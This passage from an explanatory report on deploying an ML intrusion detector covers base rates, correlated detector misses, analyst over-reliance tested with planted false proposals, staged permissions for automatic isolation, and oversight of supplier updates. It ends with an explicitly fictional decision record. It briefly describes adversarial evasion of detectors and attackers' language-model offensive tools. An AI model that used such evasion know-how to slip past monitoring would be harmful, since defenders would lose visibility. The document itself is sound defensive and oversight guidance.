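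The results are much weaker at the gateway's base rate. A false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent would mean about 180,000 false alarms a day. The reported 99.7 per cent precision was possible only because roughly 85 per cent of the test items were attacks. The experiment also scored verdicts on stored laboratory data, so it did not measure how much disruption the system would cause or prevent on a live network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs field trials. They give no separate error rates for logs that an attacker has altered.

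They also prove that adding a condition before a disruptive action can never increase the number of false disruptions. This is true of any extra condition, even a coin toss, but the proof doesn't limit how many real attacks the condition leaves running. Still, an agency can use the principle without the models. A short script could prevent a laptop from being isolated until a person or another tool had identified the program behind the suspicious connection.

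### What a second detector adds

Zhang and colleagues warn that their two models could have "correlated blind spots". The same problem limits any combination of detectors. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 per cent of attacks, and the agency raises an alert if either flags an event. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of attacks. If they always miss the same attacks, that figure is still 5 per cent.

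Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If *m* is the miss rate of each detector and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between misses | Share of attacks that both miss | Attacks missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.3 | About 1.7% | About 168 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

Even a modest correlation between the two detectors' misses removes much of the benefit of using both. The assessor should run both detectors on the same 1,000 attacks and count the ones that both miss. If each misses 50 attacks, and 30 of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 3 per cent, 12 times the 0.25 per cent expected if the misses were independent.

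The overlap may be larger under attack. Hoffman notes that an input designed to fool one model will often fool others trained for the same task. Two products may also share training data, antivirus labels or a parser. The testers should therefore try to fool the combination, and the agency should look for a second detector that works differently.

Signatures are one option, because adding harmless material that changes a model's score won't necessarily remove the bytes that a signature matches. But after a simulated attack on one organisation, CISA reported that relying on "known-bad" patterns had made it harder to detect other techniques. It also found that lists of forbidden network behaviour mostly produced unmanageable noise, and recommended listing what is allowed instead. Such a list works best where normal activity is predictable, such as on a server that should contact only four others.

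A *sandbox* is an isolated machine that runs a suspicious file and records what it does. It can expose malware whose code looks harmless until it unpacks itself, although some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. If the gateway received 100,000 files a day and each took three minutes, the agency would need more than 200 sandboxes running constantly. If it sent only the 2 per cent that most need checking, it would need about five sandboxes.

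The 2 per cent of files that the agency sends to the sandbox should include files the model flagged, files on which it gave no verdict, and a random sample of those it classified as harmless. If the agency sends only flagged files, the sandbox can remove false alarms but can't find anything the model missed.

Accepting either detector's verdict reduces misses but increases false alarms. If both have the gateway's false-positive rate, together they could raise 200 false alerts a day, more than analysts could handle alongside the true ones. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the combination misses at least 5 per cent of attacks, and nearly 10 per cent if the misses are independent. The agency could accept either detector's verdict for an alert and require both to agree for isolation.

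### Whether people catch the detector's mistakes

At ten minutes each, 190 alerts a day take about 32 hours, enough to occupy four analysts full-time. Many of the false ones will be hard to dismiss quickly. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues at Oxford, who interviewed security analysts for a 2022 paper, found that many unwanted alarms came from tools correctly detecting the activity they were designed to detect, when that activity had a legitimate explanation. An analyst who sees the accounting software's regular connections has to find out what the software is before closing the alert.

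People may also stop checking if the detector is usually right. Linda Skitka and colleagues showed this in 1999 with volunteers in a simulated flying task. Those who monitored the instruments without help responded to about 97 per cent of important events. Those who had a mostly reliable automated monitor responded to only about 59 per cent of those it missed. The volunteers were students rather than security analysts, so the percentages may not apply to the agency's staff. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that human approval makes a system safe.

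The agency can measure over-reliance by planting false proposals. Suppose it plants 50 proposals to isolate healthy laptops over a month, and analysts approve 30. Analysts would then be preventing only 40 per cent of false isolations. The agency could require analysts to record which program opened the connection before they can approve anything, and then repeat the test. It should also plant true proposals, because an analyst who refuses everything would score perfectly on the false ones.

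To keep the queue manageable, Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping alerts with the same cause and limiting how many each analyst receives in a given period. The infected laptop's 144 daily connections would become one case. Once an analyst reached the limit, less serious cases would wait, but the most serious would still go through immediately. This should reduce fatigue, but an attacker who could create serious-looking decoys could fill the queue. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on analysts. They propose measuring how long decisions take, how often people override the system and how demanding they find the work.

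### The case for acting faster

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using *agentic offensive frameworks*, tools in which language models automate parts of an intrusion, against federal agencies and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, CISA had responded to numerous incidents but did not say how many. CISA said the tools rely on familiar techniques and weaknesses but let attackers work faster and target more organisations at once.

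The FBI had issued a related alert on 13 November about a tool called ARTEX. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that in some incidents, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The security software company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. At that speed, an analyst who spent ten minutes on a detector's alert would be too late to prevent this, even if no other alerts were waiting.

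Getting permission to act can take longer still. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says an alert may arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". In its strategy published in October, CISA promises quicker deployment of new technology and tools for real-time decisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

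These figures strongly support automating some responses, but give less support for automating this detector's. The detector needs at least three connections to compare the gaps between them. If malware calls its controller every ten minutes, this takes at least 20 minutes. By then the attacker may be using a stolen password on another machine, and isolating the laptop would not stop him. If an intrusion takes three hours, an analyst with the authority to act would have time to respond.

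According to MeriTalk, CISA advises reducing exposure to the internet, improving detection and practising responses to attacks. The advice includes naming staff with authority to contain an attack, which would shorten the hour that Roth describes. The article's explicit call for automated response comes from John Harmon of Elastic, who has a commercial interest in it but also wants people to keep control of critical decisions.

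A decoy may be a better trigger for automatic isolation. If the agency sets up a file server that nobody has any reason to use, a computer that tries to log in to it is probably infected or under an intruder's control. Help Net Security reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects the new tools to set off such traps because they currently operate quickly at the expense of stealth. An attacker might still cause a healthy computer to contact the decoy, so the agency would still need the limits on provoked isolations. Roth recommends removing services and accounts that people don't need, which leaves attackers with fewer ways in and defenders with fewer urgent decisions.

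#### The allied guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States (including CISA), Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies advise organisations to increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it after failures. They also advise that a person approve any high-impact action, and that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

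The guidance is mainly about agents built on language models, which can choose between tools and plan a series of actions. A detector that can only isolate a machine or leave it alone can surprise its operators in far fewer ways. But the guidance's recommendation to sort actions by their likely impact and how easily someone can reverse them applies equally to a simple detector. An operator can reconnect a laptop in a minute but may be unable to recover a file that the detector has deleted.

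The guidance therefore allows some of the speed that seems necessary given CISA's November warning. An agency could let the detector briefly isolate an ordinary laptop automatically but require human approval for servers. Even isolating a laptop may go beyond the advice on low-risk tasks if the laptop belongs to someone who handles emergencies. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the guidance could influence what courts regard as reasonable care, so an agency that gives a system more autonomy should record its reasons.

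### Keeping permission under review

The agency can introduce each permission in stages. The detector would first record which machines it would have isolated, then propose isolations on 50 laptops, and then on more if the results are good. If it performs badly, the agency can return it to an earlier stage without switching it off. A detector that raises too many false alerts may still be useful for ranking events, and switching it off would leave analysts without help in finding about 90 malicious connections a day.

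False alerts are easy to monitor. If the true average is 100 a day and the alerts are independent, 130 or more should occur on fewer than one day in 300. In practice, false alerts often come in groups, so the agency should treat such a day as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a fault.

To monitor misses, testers could plant 20 known attacks each week. A detector with a true detection rate of 90 per cent would catch 14 or fewer in only about 1 per cent of weeks. If its rate fell to 70 per cent, that would happen in about 58 per cent of weeks, so the agency would have roughly an 83 per cent chance of noticing the drop within two weeks. Testers need to change the planted attacks regularly, or the supplier might train the model to recognise them.

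Some events should trigger a new assessment whatever the monitoring shows:

| Event | What the agency does at once | What it repeats before restoring permission |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, features or threshold | Keeps the approved version running | All the tests, including attempted evasion |
| Engineers add a data source or change a sensor or parser | Limits the detector to ranking events from that source | The comparison of live and test records, then the false-alert test |
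| Monitoring suggests drift | Suspends any permission to isolate machines and looks for the cause | Accuracy tests on recent events |
| An attacker evades the detector | Searches stored records for the same trick and adds a signature if possible | The ten-day evasion test, on the corrected version |

#### Updates without notice

A supplier may change the model without telling its customers. Hoffman describes a vendor that continuously retrains a product on data from many clients, so events on unrelated networks affect the security of a government network. The new model might be better on average but worse at the government's gateway.

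If the model runs on the agency's machines, the agency can record the hash of every approved file and refuse to load any other. If it runs in the supplier's cloud, the agency can send the same 1,000 reference events every day and compare the scores. Different scores would show that something had changed, but the agency might miss an update that affected only other kinds of event. The contract should therefore require notice of every change and let the agency keep using the old version while it tests the new one. Delay also has risks, so the two sides could agree on a shorter set of tests for urgent updates that takes a few hours, but the CrowdStrike outage is a reason not to skip testing altogether.

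Suppliers may also control the records that an agency needs after an attack. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for contracts that cover incident notification, evidence and audit rights, according to ExecutiveGov. They also discussed how hard it can be to reproduce an incident when an AI system gives different outputs under similar conditions. NIST plans to update its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, to cover AI.

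An ordinary classifier is easier to investigate, because the same model normally gives the same features the same score. For each alert, the agency should keep the original record, the features, the score, the versions of the model and parser, the threshold, and the analyst's decision and when it was made. If a language model helped to sort the alert, investigators will also need the exact text it received and produced. The agency should store all this where neither the detector nor an intruder on the same machine can change it.

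### A decision record for the gateway detector

The agency could put its decision on one page. The results below are as fictional as the detector:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| System | Detector version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.80, with the sensor and parser versions used in the tests |
| Task and period | Outbound connections from office computers at the main gateway, 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
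| Assumed attacker | Can buy the product and change his own traffic, but can't change anything inside the agency |
| Evidence | No false alerts on 300,000 benign connections. It caught 99 of 100 unrelated malware tools, and 78 of 100 after testers with their own copy disguised them |
| Permission granted | Rank events and raise alerts |
| Permission on trial | Propose isolation on 50 laptops from 1 February, if analysts reject at least 45 of 50 planted false proposals in January and approve at least 45 of 50 true ones |
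| Permission refused | Isolate any machine automatically. The agency has not yet run the trial of at least three weeks, and nobody has tested whether an attacker can provoke false isolations |
| Known weaknesses | Testers who knew the model, threshold and defence reduced detection to 67 of 100 tools. An old domain and a popular relay service can hide a connection |
| Other defences | Signatures and the file sandbox stay in use. Testers count the attacks that all of them miss |
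| Monitoring | Daily count of false alerts, 20 planted attacks a week, and a daily check that every sensor is sending data |
| Reduce to ranking only if | False alerts average more than 100 a day over a week, or the detector catches 14 or fewer planted attacks in a week |
| Supplier's duties | Give notice of every change, keep version 4.2 available, and provide technical records within 24 hours of an incident |
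| Who decides | The duty manager can reduce permission at any hour. Only the authorizing official can restore or extend it, after seeing new test results |
| Expiry | Permission ends on 31 March 2027 unless the official renews it |
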